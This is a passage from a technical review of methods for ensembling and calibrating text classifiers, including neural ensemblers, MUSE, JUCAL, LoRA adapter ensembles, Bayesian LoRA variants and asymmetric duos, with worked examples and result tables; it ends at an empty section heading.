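Greedy selection uses a fixed weight for each model across all texts, although one model may be better on short texts and another on long ones. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network that computes weights for each text from all the models' predicted probabilities. In a second version, called stacking, the network computes the class scores directly.

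Such a network can overfit more easily than greedy selection, because it has many more numbers to fit. In particular, it may learn to rely on one model that happened to do well on the validation texts. The remedy is to hide models at random during training. At each training step, the software keeps each model with a probability of 0.25 and leaves out the rest. If $f_m$ is the network's raw score for model *m*, and $r_m$ is 1 if the software keeps the model and 0 if not, the weights are

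$$\theta_m = \frac{r_m\, e^{f_m}}{\sum_j r_j\, e^{f_j}}$$

During training, the model that the network relies on most is missing three times out of four, so the network has to learn to combine the others. After training, it uses all the models.

A version of the network had the lowest average NLL on the image collections and on tabular regression, but greedy selection had the lowest on tabular classification. On the text collection, the version of the network that computes weights tied with greedy selection. Average NLL relative to the single best model was 0.695 for that version, 0.694 for Greedy-50 and 0.756 for stacking. The tie may be due to the number of classes, because the network's advantage over greedy selection was clearest on datasets with many classes and the text datasets have at most 14.

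A greedy variant that adds a model only if the validation score strictly improves did somewhat worse, at 0.727. In the three-model example, this rule would have stopped after the third addition and missed the better weights at the fifth. CatBoost, which builds decision trees from the models' predictions, had the lowest NLL, at 0.689, but its error rate was about 3% higher than the single best model's.

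The paper also tested stacking with smaller shares of the validation data, down to 1%. The NLL rose, though only modestly on three of the collections. The test did not include greedy selection, so it is unclear which method works better with few labels.

For a team that wants to limit compute, a more basic drawback is that the network needs the predictions of every model in the library before it can compute any weights, so a library of 125 models requires 125 forward passes per text. The paper reports that the network is faster than greedy selection, but this refers to the time taken to fit the ensemble, not to classify new texts.

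*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) presents MUSE, a method that chooses a group of models separately for each text, without using the text's label. Four instruction-tuned language models each answer a yes-or-no question ten times, and the share of "yes" answers serves as the model's probability. The greedy version starts with the model whose probability is furthest from 50% and adds the others in order of confidence. It stops when a new model would raise the disagreement within the group by more than a set tolerance, and then averages the group's probabilities.

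MUSE measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* with midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, it is

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the two agree and at most ln 2, or 0.693.

Greedy selection does nearly the opposite in the three-model example, where C is useful because it disagrees with A. Leaving out the models that disagree with the most confident one also tends to keep confidence high, which is risky if that model is overconfident.

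The calibration results are mixed. On questions about common misconceptions, the best version of MUSE had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 38 points, against 19 for the largest of the four models alone, using repeated answers. In predicting whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least seven days, the greedy version had an ECE of 35 points, against 3 for a plain average of all the models. For stays of at least three days, the greedy version had a better Brier score than the plain average (0.275 against 0.410), but its ECE was still higher. MUSE chooses among the models only after all of them have answered, so leaving some out doesn't reduce the computation needed for inference.

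## Calibrating label noise and model disagreement separately

An ensemble can be underconfident on texts where its members agree and overconfident on texts where they disagree. One temperature can't correct both errors, because it either raises or lowers confidence everywhere. JUCAL (Joint Uncertainty Calibration), which Heiss and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses two numbers instead. One scales the uncertainty within each member's prediction, which serves to estimate label noise, and the other scales the disagreement between members, which serves to estimate what the models have not learned.

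Rahaman and Thiery found that ensembles of image classifiers trained on only 1,000 pictures were more overconfident the further a test picture was from the training pictures. A temperature fitted to the average picture is therefore too low for unusual pictures and too high for ordinary ones.

### The formula

Let $f_m$ be the logits that member $m$ gives for a text, and $\bar f$ the mean of these logits over all $M$ members. JUCAL's probabilities are

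$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

The number $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature shared by all members. The number $c_2$ increases each member's distance from the mean logits when above 1 and reduces it when below 1. Setting both to 1 leaves the ensemble unchanged. Setting only $c_2$ to 1 gives a shared temperature applied before averaging. At $c_2 = 0$, every member's logits become the mean logits, so disagreement no longer affects the result.

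Suppose two models label two forum posts as allowed or not allowed. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits, called the log-odds, matters. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.881. Both models give the first post log-odds of 2 for "allowed". For the second post, one gives 3 and the other gives 1. The table shows the effect of JUCAL with $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 3$.

| | First post | Second post |
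|---|---|---|
| Models' log-odds | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Average probability before JUCAL | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| Log-odds after dividing by 0.8 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 3.75 and 1.25 |
| Log-odds after tripling the distance from their mean | 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.25 and −1.25 |
| Average probability after JUCAL | 0.924 | 0.610 |

Confidence rises on the post where the models agree and falls on the one where they disagree. If the platform sends every post below 90% confidence to a reviewer, it now handles the first post automatically.

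JUCAL can also reverse which of two posts gets the higher probability, which a temperature applied after averaging can't do here. If the models give one post log-odds of 4 and 2, and another 2.5 and 2.5, the average probabilities are 0.931 and 0.924 before correction, and 0.750 and 0.958 after correction with the same two constants.

The second post also shows that the correction can be drastic. One model gave "allowed" a probability of 73%, but after the stretching this counts as 22%, an answer that neither model gave. With three or more models, the stretching can overturn a unanimous verdict. Suppose three models give "allowed" log-odds of 6, 0.5 and 0.5. All three favour "allowed", and their average probability is 0.75. With the same constants, the average falls to 0.35 and the verdict becomes "not allowed". A team that uses JUCAL should therefore check accuracy as well as calibration.

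### Fitting the two numbers

JUCAL needs the members' stored predictions on validation texts and the true labels. The procedure is a grid search:

1. For each pair of values on a coarse grid, compute the ensemble's probabilities with the formula and their negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the validation texts.
2. Keep the pair with the lowest NLL.
3. Search a finer grid that extends 20% above and below each of the two values, and keep the best pair there.

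On the full tweet dataset, the search took about 4 seconds for five models and 16 seconds for fifty. The slowest search, with fifty models and DBpedia's 112,000 validation texts, took about 13 minutes on an ordinary processor.

As with temperature scaling, the logarithms of stored probabilities can replace the logits. They may differ from the logits by a constant for each model, but Heiss and colleagues prove that such constants don't change the result. Probabilities rounded to zero could do more harm than in temperature scaling, because a large $c_2$ multiplies the differences between models.

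### Results on the stored predictions

Heiss and colleagues applied JUCAL to the public collection of Pineda Arango and colleagues. They ran greedy selection with 5 and 50 additions, then compared the uncorrected ensembles with the same ensembles corrected either by a single temperature fitted after averaging or by JUCAL. They repeated this for five random splits of the labelled texts into validation and test sets, which is presumably why the uncorrected values differ slightly from those in the previous section. The table gives the mean test NLL. "10%" means the models were trained on a tenth of the training texts.

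| Dataset | Greedy-5 | Greedy-5, one temperature | Greedy-5, JUCAL | Greedy-50 | Greedy-50, one temperature | Greedy-50, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, full | 0.0376 | 0.0348 | 0.0290 | 0.0349 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 |
| News, full | 0.1682 | 0.1618 | 0.1479 | 0.1541 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 |
| SST-2, full | 0.1359 | 0.1208 | 0.1143 | 0.1137 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 |
| SetFit, full | 0.5465 | 0.5431 | 0.4965 | 0.5310 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 |
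| Tweets, full | 0.5095 | 0.5012 | 0.4772 | 0.4763 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 |
| IMDB, full | 0.1171 | 0.1018 | 0.1005 | 0.1050 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 |
| DBpedia, 10% | 0.0432 | 0.0341 | 0.0326 | 0.0352 | 0.0346 | 0.0305 |
| News, 10% | 0.2321 | 0.2050 | 0.1966 | 0.1967 | 0.1964 | 0.1899 |
| SST-2, 10% | 0.1534 | 0.1472 | 0.1396 | 0.1320 | 0.1320 | 0.1309 |
| SetFit, 10% | 0.4067 | 0.4051 | 0.3684 | 0.3594 | 0.3594 | 0.3480 |
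| Tweets, 10% | 0.5311 | 0.5294 | 0.5205 | 0.4980 | 0.4979 | 0.4979 |
| IMDB, 10% | 0.1334 | 0.1314 | 0.1303 | 0.1258 | 0.1255 | 0.1257 |

JUCAL gives Greedy-5 a lower NLL than a single temperature does on all twelve dataset versions, but the benefit varies a lot. On full IMDB, a single temperature achieves 92% of JUCAL's total NLL reduction, so JUCAL's extra parameter adds little. A single temperature achieves only 7% of the reduction on full SetFit and 26% on full tweets.

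For Greedy-50, Heiss and colleagues write that JUCAL beats every ensemble without JUCAL on all twelve versions. Their table shows two small exceptions. JUCAL ties with a single temperature on the 10% tweets and is slightly worse on 10% IMDB.

### Can five models match fifty?

The paper's best-known claim is that five models with JUCAL can outperform fifty without it, using as little as a tenth of the inference compute. On the full datasets, Greedy-5 with JUCAL has a lower NLL than uncorrected Greedy-50 on four of six, and a slightly higher one on SST-2 and tweets. The results are much less favourable on the 10% versions, where Greedy-5 with JUCAL is clearly better only on DBpedia, ties on News (0.1966 against 0.1967) and has a higher NLL on the other four. Calibrating Greedy-50 with a single temperature hardly changes the comparison, except that Greedy-5 with JUCAL is then very slightly worse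 on the 10% version of News.

The 95% confidence intervals of the two ensembles overlap on five of the twelve versions, so those differences could be noise. On the other seven, Greedy-5 with JUCAL is better on four (the full versions of DBpedia, SetFit and IMDB, and the 10% version of DBpedia) and worse on three (the 10% versions of SST-2, SetFit and tweets). The intervals reflect only the random division into validation and test texts, not how much the results would change with newly fine-tuned models.

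Heiss and colleagues also ran paired significance tests at the 5% level, comparing each method with the best one in the table. They report that most of JUCAL's reductions in Greedy-50's NLL are significant, and that other methods almost never beat JUCAL significantly on any score. These tests don't directly compare five corrected models with fifty uncorrected ones, so they can't settle the claim about ensemble size.

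The saving in compute may also be less than tenfold, because two of the four wins on full datasets are on DBpedia and SetFit, where Greedy-50 needs at most 25 forward passes.

A team that already has fifty models would presumably apply JUCAL to them too. When both ensembles use it, Greedy-50 has the lower NLL on eleven of the twelve versions, all except full SetFit, but its lead is much smaller than without JUCAL. On the full datasets, Greedy-5's NLL is 3–20% higher than Greedy-50's without JUCAL and at most 5% higher with it. On the 10% versions, the gap shrinks from 6–23% to 4–7%. For many uses, a gap of that size would not justify several times the compute.

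Models trained on less data probably differ more in what they have learned, which would explain why the larger ensemble keeps more of its advantage in that case. Scaling up the disagreement among five models can lower the ensemble's confidence to a suitable level, but it can't add what only the other models in the larger ensemble have learned.

### Ranking and set size

The evidence for using five models is stronger on scores that depend on how texts rank by confidence. The next table shows the number of datasets on which Greedy-5 with JUCAL beats uncorrected Greedy-50.

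| Score | Full datasets (of 6) | 10% versions (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 4 | 2, one of them by 0.0001 |
| Accuracy-rejection area | 6 | 2 |
| AUROC by classes | 6 | 2 |
| Average set size | 6 | 3 |

The largest improvement is on full SetFit, where JUCAL raises Greedy-5's accuracy-rejection area from 0.892 to 0.924 and cuts the average prediction set from 2.66 classes to 2.24. On full tweets, the area rises from 0.910 to 0.921 and the sets shrink from 2.33 classes to 2.13. On full IMDB, neither score improves. JUCAL makes one result worse, increasing Greedy-5's average set on 10% DBpedia from 1.37 classes to 1.45.

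Part of the advantage in set size does not come from JUCAL, because uncorrected Greedy-5 already has smaller sets than uncorrected Greedy-50 on five of the twelve versions. Adding members to an ensemble can make the sets larger even when it lowers the NLL.

Heiss and colleagues also compared the methods after applying conformal prediction with a fresh labelled set. They report that JUCAL outperformed both the uncorrected and the temperature-scaled ensembles on coverage and set size together in 22 of 24 experiments.

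A shared temperature applied before averaging can also change the ranking, but sometimes only slightly. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested this on texts whose labels are a matter of opinion. For its main method, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 19.3 to 7.9 points, but the order of the texts by confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.97 between the old and new orders. That method's members are sets of weights sampled during training, so they may have been too similar for the scaling to reorder many texts. The public collection instead mixes five different pretrained models.

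### Why scaling each member first harms ECE

Averaging members that are already calibrated makes the ensemble underconfident. This is why scaling the members before averaging did so badly on ECE in Heiss and colleagues' tests, although it came second to JUCAL on most other scores. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) links this underconfidence to accuracy by showing that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on average, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member.

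Suppose each member is right 90% of the time and has an average confidence of 90%. The ensemble's average confidence is at most 90%, so if it is right 93% of the time, it is underconfident by at least three points. The ECE gets worse as averaging improves accuracy more.

The NLL penalizes this underconfidence only lightly. With two classes, reporting 90% for predictions that are right 93% of the time raises the NLL by

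$$0.93 \ln\frac{0.93}{0.90} + 0.07 \ln\frac{0.07}{0.10} \approx 0.006$$

A slightly better ranking can easily make up for that.

Tuning each ensemble member's temperature separately can worsen the calibration of the ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) reports that separate temperatures improved the ECE of individual image classifiers on CIFAR-10 but worsened that of their ensemble. It also confirms Rahaman and Thiery's finding that one shared temperature works about equally well before or after averaging. A shared temperature improved the ECE of an ensemble of eight small recurrent networks on the news dataset, but it sometimes harmed an ensemble for classifying molecules.

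*Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) keeps the separately scaled members and fits a second temperature to their average.

JUCAL avoids the problem differently, by choosing $c_1$ and $c_2$ to minimize the NLL of the averaged prediction, so the members can stay overconfident if that lowers it. In all 24 text experiments, its ECE was at least as good as that from scaling the members before averaging. Heiss and colleagues don't claim the same against a single temperature fitted after averaging, so a team that cares mainly about ECE should test both methods.

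### Whether the two numbers separate two kinds of uncertainty

$c_1$ can be read as a correction for label noise and $c_2$ as a correction for missing knowledge, though this reading may be too simple. Heiss and colleagues measure the two kinds of uncertainty with entropy, which is higher when probabilities are more evenly spread. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the members' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the aleatoric estimate.

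For the second forum post, with log-odds of 3 and 1, JUCAL lowers the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from 0.39 to 0.27 and raises the estimate of epistemic uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.40. Tripling the disagreement raises the epistemic estimate, but it also pushes one model close to certainty, which lowers the aleatoric estimate. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that no method can adjust the two completely separately.

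Heiss and colleagues found some evidence that the epistemic and aleatoric estimates behave differently. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets for Greedy-50 with JUCAL, and on five for Greedy-5. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent decrease. This fits the definitions, since more training texts should reduce only epistemic uncertainty. On SetFit and DBpedia, however, the number of models to select from also differed between the full and 10% versions. They also call the estimates noisy and hard to compare between datasets.

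The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for models that analyse optical pulse measurements, warns that popular methods produce significantly correlated estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It is therefore safer to treat $c_1$ and $c_2$ as two useful settings than as measurements of separate quantities. JUCAL's lower NLL doesn't depend on how they are interpreted.

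### Unfamiliar texts

Heiss and colleagues expect JUCAL to help most on inputs far from the training data. Neural networks often continue a trend there, so their logits keep growing. Suppose two models' log-odds grow from 3 and 1 to 15 and 5 as a text becomes more extreme. The models now disagree more in log-odds, but both give probabilities above 0.99, with an average of 0.997. Doubling the temperature lowers that average only to 0.96, while JUCAL, with the constants from the first example, lowers it to 0.50.

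Such caution isn't always right. Heiss and colleagues give the example of an electronic component that always fails above 100 degrees. A model that has seen temperatures only up to 120 degrees should still be nearly certain that the component will fail at 500. The validation texts can't show which kind of extrapolation is appropriate, because they come from the same source as the training texts. Fitting $c_2$ to them assumes that disagreement on unfamiliar texts needs the same multiplier.

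The text experiments don't test this assumption, since every test set comes from the same source as its validation set. The paper uses artificial problems with one or two input variables to illustrate behaviour far from the training data.

Image experiments conflict on how useful disagreement between models is. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive at ranking its predictions on familiar photographs by how likely they were to be wrong, but a deep ensemble was clearly better at detecting very different pictures, such as close-ups of textures. Abe and colleagues had earlier found that disagreement added little to the members' own uncertainty. Neither study tested JUCAL.

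### How much labelled data JUCAL needs

Heiss and colleagues list their large calibration sets, of 5,000 to 112,000 texts, as a limitation. The 10% versions have the same limitation, because only their training sets are smaller. For 10% IMDB, for instance, the models were trained on 2,000 reviews, while selection and calibration used 5,000. In all six 10% versions, the validation set is about two to three times the size of the training set. In practice, a team with that many labelled texts would train on most of them.

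This also affects one of the paper's most striking results. On DBpedia, Greedy-5 with JUCAL, trained on a tenth of the data, has an NLL of 0.0326, lower than the 0.0331 of the best ensemble without JUCAL trained on all of it. But the JUCAL result used 44,800 entries for training and another 112,000 for calibration.

With 200 labelled texts, $c_2$ could be very unreliable, because only texts on which the members disagree provide much information about it. If they disagree noticeably on one text in ten, 20 labels largely determine $c_2$, and a few unusual ones could change it a lot. Overfitting by greedy selection on the same texts would make this worse. Nobody seems to have measured how many labels JUCAL needs before it reliably beats a single temperature.

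Fredsgaard and Schmidt varied the share of labelled data they set aside for validation and usually got the best results from temperature scaling with 1% to 5%. Smaller shares made the temperature unstable, and larger ones left too little data for training. On the news dataset, that range would be 1,200 to 6,000 texts, whereas the public collection sets aside 24,000. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also gave each network a different validation set that partly overlapped with those of two others. This leaves more data for training and worked better when the validation share was large, but a team can then evaluate networks only in pairs on texts that neither has trained on.

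Better training may also reduce the need for correction. Temperature scaling brought no significant further benefit when Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training all members at the point where the ensemble's validation NLL was best. They didn't test JUCAL, which might still improve the ranking.

### Selecting models with JUCAL in mind

Greedy selection minimizes the NLL of the uncorrected average, so it may reject a model that would be useful after JUCAL. Heiss and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting JUCAL to a small initial ensemble and using the corrected NLL to choose further models. They refit JUCAL's two numbers after every addition in one version and kept the initial values in the other.

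With up to 50 additions, each variant lowered the NLL on four of the six full datasets, but on only one of the six 10% versions, compared with ordinary selection followed by JUCAL. On full tweets, both reduced it from 0.468 to 0.459. They didn't test these variants with five additions, where a single poor choice matters more. They also describe, but didn't test, a version of greedy selection that continues until it has five distinct models, which would use the whole budget of five forward passes.

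### Independent evidence

Heiss and colleagues call the February paper a preliminary version of an ongoing project and say they will add more evaluations. Neither an expanded version nor an independent test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest supporting evidence comes from a related method for regression, which also scales two kinds of uncertainty separately. It did well on 17 datasets, but two of JUCAL's authors helped develop it.

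The text models are also old and small by current standards. Newer models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint might disagree less, or in less informative ways. JUCAL can amplify small disagreements, but this helps only if the models disagree more on texts they misclassify.

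## Cheaper ensemble members: adapters, shared models and a small second model

An ensemble of five large language models normally takes five times the storage and computation of one. Several designs reduce these requirements, but some save only storage, and researchers often call both kinds of saving "efficient". The table shows what each design adds when a classifier combines *M* predictions.

| Design | Stored for each extra member | Computation per text |
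|---|---|---|
| Separately fine-tuned models | A whole model | *M* forward passes |
| LoRA adapters on one model | A few million weights | *M* forward passes |
| Several classification layers on one model | A few thousand weights | About one forward pass |
| Random draws from one Bayesian adapter | Nothing | One forward pass per draw |
| A large model and a small second one | The small model | One large and one small pass |

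### LoRA ensembles

LoRA leaves the pretrained weights frozen, so the members of an ensemble can share one copy of them, and each member needs only its own set of added weights, called an adapter. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) applies this to LLaMA-13B. The model takes up 25 GB on disk and loads in about six seconds, while an adapter takes up 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. Five members therefore need about 25 GB instead of 125 GB.

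LoRA usually starts with random numbers in the matrix *A* and zeros in *B*, so the product *BA* is zero and every ensemble member initially makes the same predictions as the pretrained model. Their predictions then diverge because the members have different *A* matrices and see the training examples in different orders. Wang and colleagues varied each of these alone on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions. Either was enough to make an ensemble useful, and the order of examples mattered more.

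Sharing the frozen weights doesn't save much computation. In a layer with frozen weights $W_0$, member *i* computes

$$h_i = W_0 x_i + B_i A_i x_i$$

All members receive the same input in the first adapted layer, so the software could compute $W_0 x$ once there. Their outputs differ, so in later layers $W_0$ has to multiply a different vector for each member. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the frozen part takes 16.8 million multiplications per token and a rank-8 adapter takes about 66,000. The ensemble stores the frozen weights once but has to multiply by them *M* times. Wang and colleagues' claim of "almost the same computational overhead as using the original model" is therefore true of memory but not of arithmetic.

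On six sets of multiple-choice questions, an ensemble of five adapters was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, but it was still severely overconfident when the training set was small. After training on 411 science and engineering questions with four options each, the ensemble answered 41% of the test questions correctly and had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 4.04. Assigning each option a probability of 25% would have given an NLL of 1.39. A very strong penalty on the size of *B* stopped the NLL from rising like this, and combining the penalty with the ensemble gave the lowest NLL. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their ensembles with temperature scaling, which would presumably also have removed much of the excess NLL.

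Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, found similar results with an ensemble of five adapters on Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble's loss rose much less than a single member's when training went on too long. On two small sets of exam questions, the ensemble did no better than a single member. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the models overfitting before they learned anything general.

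They also found a case where using disagreement between members to detect unfamiliar topics would have flagged the familiar one. The members of an ensemble trained on science and engineering questions disagreed more about new questions of that kind than about social science or common sense questions, which the ensemble hadn't trained on. They attribute this to the model never properly learning science and engineering, the harder subject.

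### Running the adapters side by side

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the adapters in memory and processes the members together. The paper compares 16 such members with 16 separate image classifiers of 87 million weights each. The shared version had about a fourteenth of the weights, used a ninth of the memory at inference, and classified one image in 15 milliseconds instead of 83.

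The response is faster because a single image leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so the processor can run 16 members at once with little delay. The total work is no smaller, since every member still needs its own forward pass, as Mühlematter and colleagues note. In training, where the processor handled 32 images at a time, an epoch took 1,832 seconds with shared weights and 1,824 without. A moderation platform that already fills its processors with posts would probably see little speed-up either.

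The same paper reports one of the few direct tests on ordinary text classification. Mühlematter and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and tested it on 872 of them. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all weights trained | 92.5 | 6.4 | 0.345 |
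| One model with LoRA | 91.6 | 5.9 | 0.292 |
| Eight models, all weights trained | 93.2 | 4.7 | 0.234 |
| Eight LoRA adapters | 92.7 | 3.8 | 0.208 |

The adapters gave better probabilities than eight full models, although their accuracy was half a point lower, a difference of only about four sentences. Part of the advantage seems to come from LoRA itself, since a single LoRA model already had a lower NLL than a single fully fine-tuned one. LoRA does not always have this advantage. *HypeLoRA* (2026) tested a larger model related to BERT and found that full fine-tuning gave the lower ECE on SST-2, while LoRA gave the lower ECE on two other text tasks. The SST-2 comparison between adapters and full models also lacks a temperature-scaled single model. A single model had an ECE of about six points, so temperature scaling could have improved it considerably.

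Adapters may suit ensembles better than expected, given Zhou and colleagues' argument that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up too similar. On images of skin lesions, Mühlematter and colleagues found that LoRA members disagreed more than fully fine-tuned ones, whose weights stayed close to the shared starting point. But averaging lowers confidence more when members disagree more. On small images in 100 classes, one LoRA model had an ECE of 1.4 points and an ensemble of sixteen had 3.5, because the average was underconfident. The ensemble still reduced NLL from 0.671 to 0.587, and temperature scaling corrected the remaining miscalibration.

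### Several classification layers on one model

Putting several classification layers on one model is the only design here that adds ensemble members with almost no extra computation at inference. The model processes the text once and produces one vector, and each layer turns that vector into its own set of logits. With three classes and a vector of 1,024 numbers, an extra layer takes about 3,000 multiplications, compared with billions for the model.

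The weakness is that every layer gets the same vector. If the vector doesn't capture the sarcasm in a tweet, none of the layers can recover it, and they all make the same mistake. The layers also tend to become identical. When the model underneath is frozen, the training loss is convex in a layer's weights, so with a slight penalty on large weights there is only one best solution, and training moves every layer towards it from any starting point.

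Wang and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-13B, training only the part of the output layer that scores the answer letters. This ensemble got 52% of CommonsenseQA questions right with an NLL of 1.25, while the LoRA ensemble got 83% right with an NLL of 0.58. On the two smallest training sets, it had a lower NLL than the LoRA ensemble, but only because it was less confident. Both ensembles had a higher NLL there than they would have had by giving every option equal probability.

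Training the shared model together with its classification layers should help with the low accuracy, but those layers still all use the same vector. Zhou and colleagues report that such "shallow ensembles" have weaker and less consistent benefits than ensembles of separate models, and that a single model is sometimes better at identifying its own mistakes. A compromise is to give each member its own copy of the model's last few layers as well. If five members share the first 20 of 24 layers and each has its own last four, a text passes through 40 layers. This takes about 1.7 times the computation of one model, compared with five times for five separate models.

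A model soup also needs only one forward pass, because it averages the weights of several fine-tuned models instead of their predictions. This works because models fine-tuned from one checkpoint often have similar weights, which also makes them less useful as an ensemble. A soup makes only one prediction, so there is no disagreement between models to measure or to scale with JUCAL's second number.

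### Drawing members from a Bayesian adapter

The adapters in an ensemble are a handful of plausible solutions to the same training problem. Bayesian methods describe the plausible solutions with a probability distribution, $p(\theta \mid D)$, over the adapter's weights *θ* given the training data *D*. The prediction is the average over this distribution, which *S* random draws can approximate:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

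Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a large model, so the methods differ in how they approximate it.

Laplace-LoRA starts from an ordinary trained adapter. If a single weight *θ* moves slightly from its trained value *θ*\*, the total training loss rises by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where *h* is the curvature. The method treats the weight as normally distributed around *θ*\* with variance 1/*h*, so a weight that the data determine precisely has high curvature and a narrow distribution. For each new text, the software uses gradients to estimate how much the uncertainty in the weights would change each logit. The method needs no retraining, but computing the gradients slows inference.

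BLoB instead learns an average and a spread for the adapter's weights during fine-tuning. For each text, it usually samples the weights ten times and runs a forward pass with each sample.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third method. It draws two small matrices per layer that determine most of the adapter, so there are fewer random quantities to learn. The paper compares the three methods on Llama 2 7B, using six sets of commonsense and science questions. It also tests the models trained on one of these sets, OpenBookQA, on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The table gives running time relative to ordinary LoRA, and the NLL averaged over the six question sets and over the four exam subjects.

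| | Running time | NLL, familiar | NLL, exam subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| With one temperature | About 1 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.4 | 0.57 | 1.39 |
| BLoB | 6.3 | 0.53 | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 2.8 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

The table gives BLoB's running time for four draws but its scores for ten, so achieving those scores takes longer than the listed time. On familiar questions, scaling by a single temperature achieves 92% of BLoB's improvement with almost no computation.

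On the exam subjects, BLoB does much worse than temperature scaling. Giving four options equal probabilities would score an NLL of 1.39, and only Bayesian-LoRA is clearly better than that. However, Bayesian-LoRA has a higher NLL than temperature scaling on two of the six familiar datasets. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), C-LoRA, another LoRA-based method, was also poorly calibrated under a large shift. After training on OpenBookQA, it had an ECE of 6.5 points on new questions from that set, 26 on chemistry and 30 on physics.

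The table from Mühlematter and colleagues has a counterpart for text classification. On SST-2, Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower ECE than eight adapters (3.6 points against 3.8), but its NLL was higher (0.247 against 0.208) and its accuracy was two points lower. It also took more than ten times as long to run.

### Adding a small second model

A smaller second member reduces storage and computation. Zhou and colleagues showed with image classifiers that adding a second network could help even if it used only a tenth of the first one's computation, and called such a pair an Asymmetric Duo. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*.

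They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B separately with LoRA on each of six multiple-choice datasets, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The logits of the two models, $z_\text{large}$ and $z_\text{small}$, are then added with two weights:

$$z_\text{duo} = \alpha\, z_\text{large} + \beta\, z_\text{small}$$

The software chooses non-negative weights *α* and *β* that minimize the NLL on validation questions, which takes a few seconds with stored logits. The weights don't have to add up to one, so they can shrink the logits as well as mix them. With *β* = 0, the formula is ordinary temperature scaling with *T* = 1/*α*.

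On CommonsenseQA, the fitted weights were 0.120 for the large model and 0.071 for the small one. Suppose there are only two options and the large model's logit for A is 20 higher than for B, which makes A nearly certain. Multiplying by 0.120 reduces the difference to 2.4, or a probability of 92% for A. If the small model's logit for A is 10 higher than for B, it adds 0.71 and the probability rises to 96%. If its logit for B is 10 higher instead, the probability falls to 84%. The combined prediction switches to B only if the small model's margin for B is more than 1.7 times the large model's margin for A.

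The table gives the NLL of five methods. "Two averaged" is the average probability of two 7B models trained with different seeds.

| Dataset | 7B alone | Two averaged | 7B with one temperature | Duo | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2.075 | 1.682 | 0.496 | 0.469 | 1.347 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.655 | 0.538 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.557 | 1.925 | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.361 |
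| OpenBookQA | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.357 | 0.302 | 0.240 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.340 | 0.319 | 0.268 | 0.262 | 0.247 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.333 | 0.295 | 0.183 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| Approximate computation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 10 |

The Duo has the lowest NLL on ARC-Challenge and the second-lowest on the other five datasets, behind BLoB, which takes about eight times as much computation. The Duo's accuracy is within 0.4 points of the large model's on every dataset.

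Long training partly explains the very high numbers in the first column. Akturk and colleagues trained for 10,080 steps, with four questions per step, on every dataset except CommonsenseQA. ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions, so training went through them about 36 times. The long training may also be why Laplace-LoRA did badly in their tests, with an NLL of 1.212 on ARC-Challenge. Lin and colleagues, who stopped training at the best validation NLL, found Laplace-LoRA slightly better than temperature scaling on all six of their datasets.

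### Separating the second model from the rescaling

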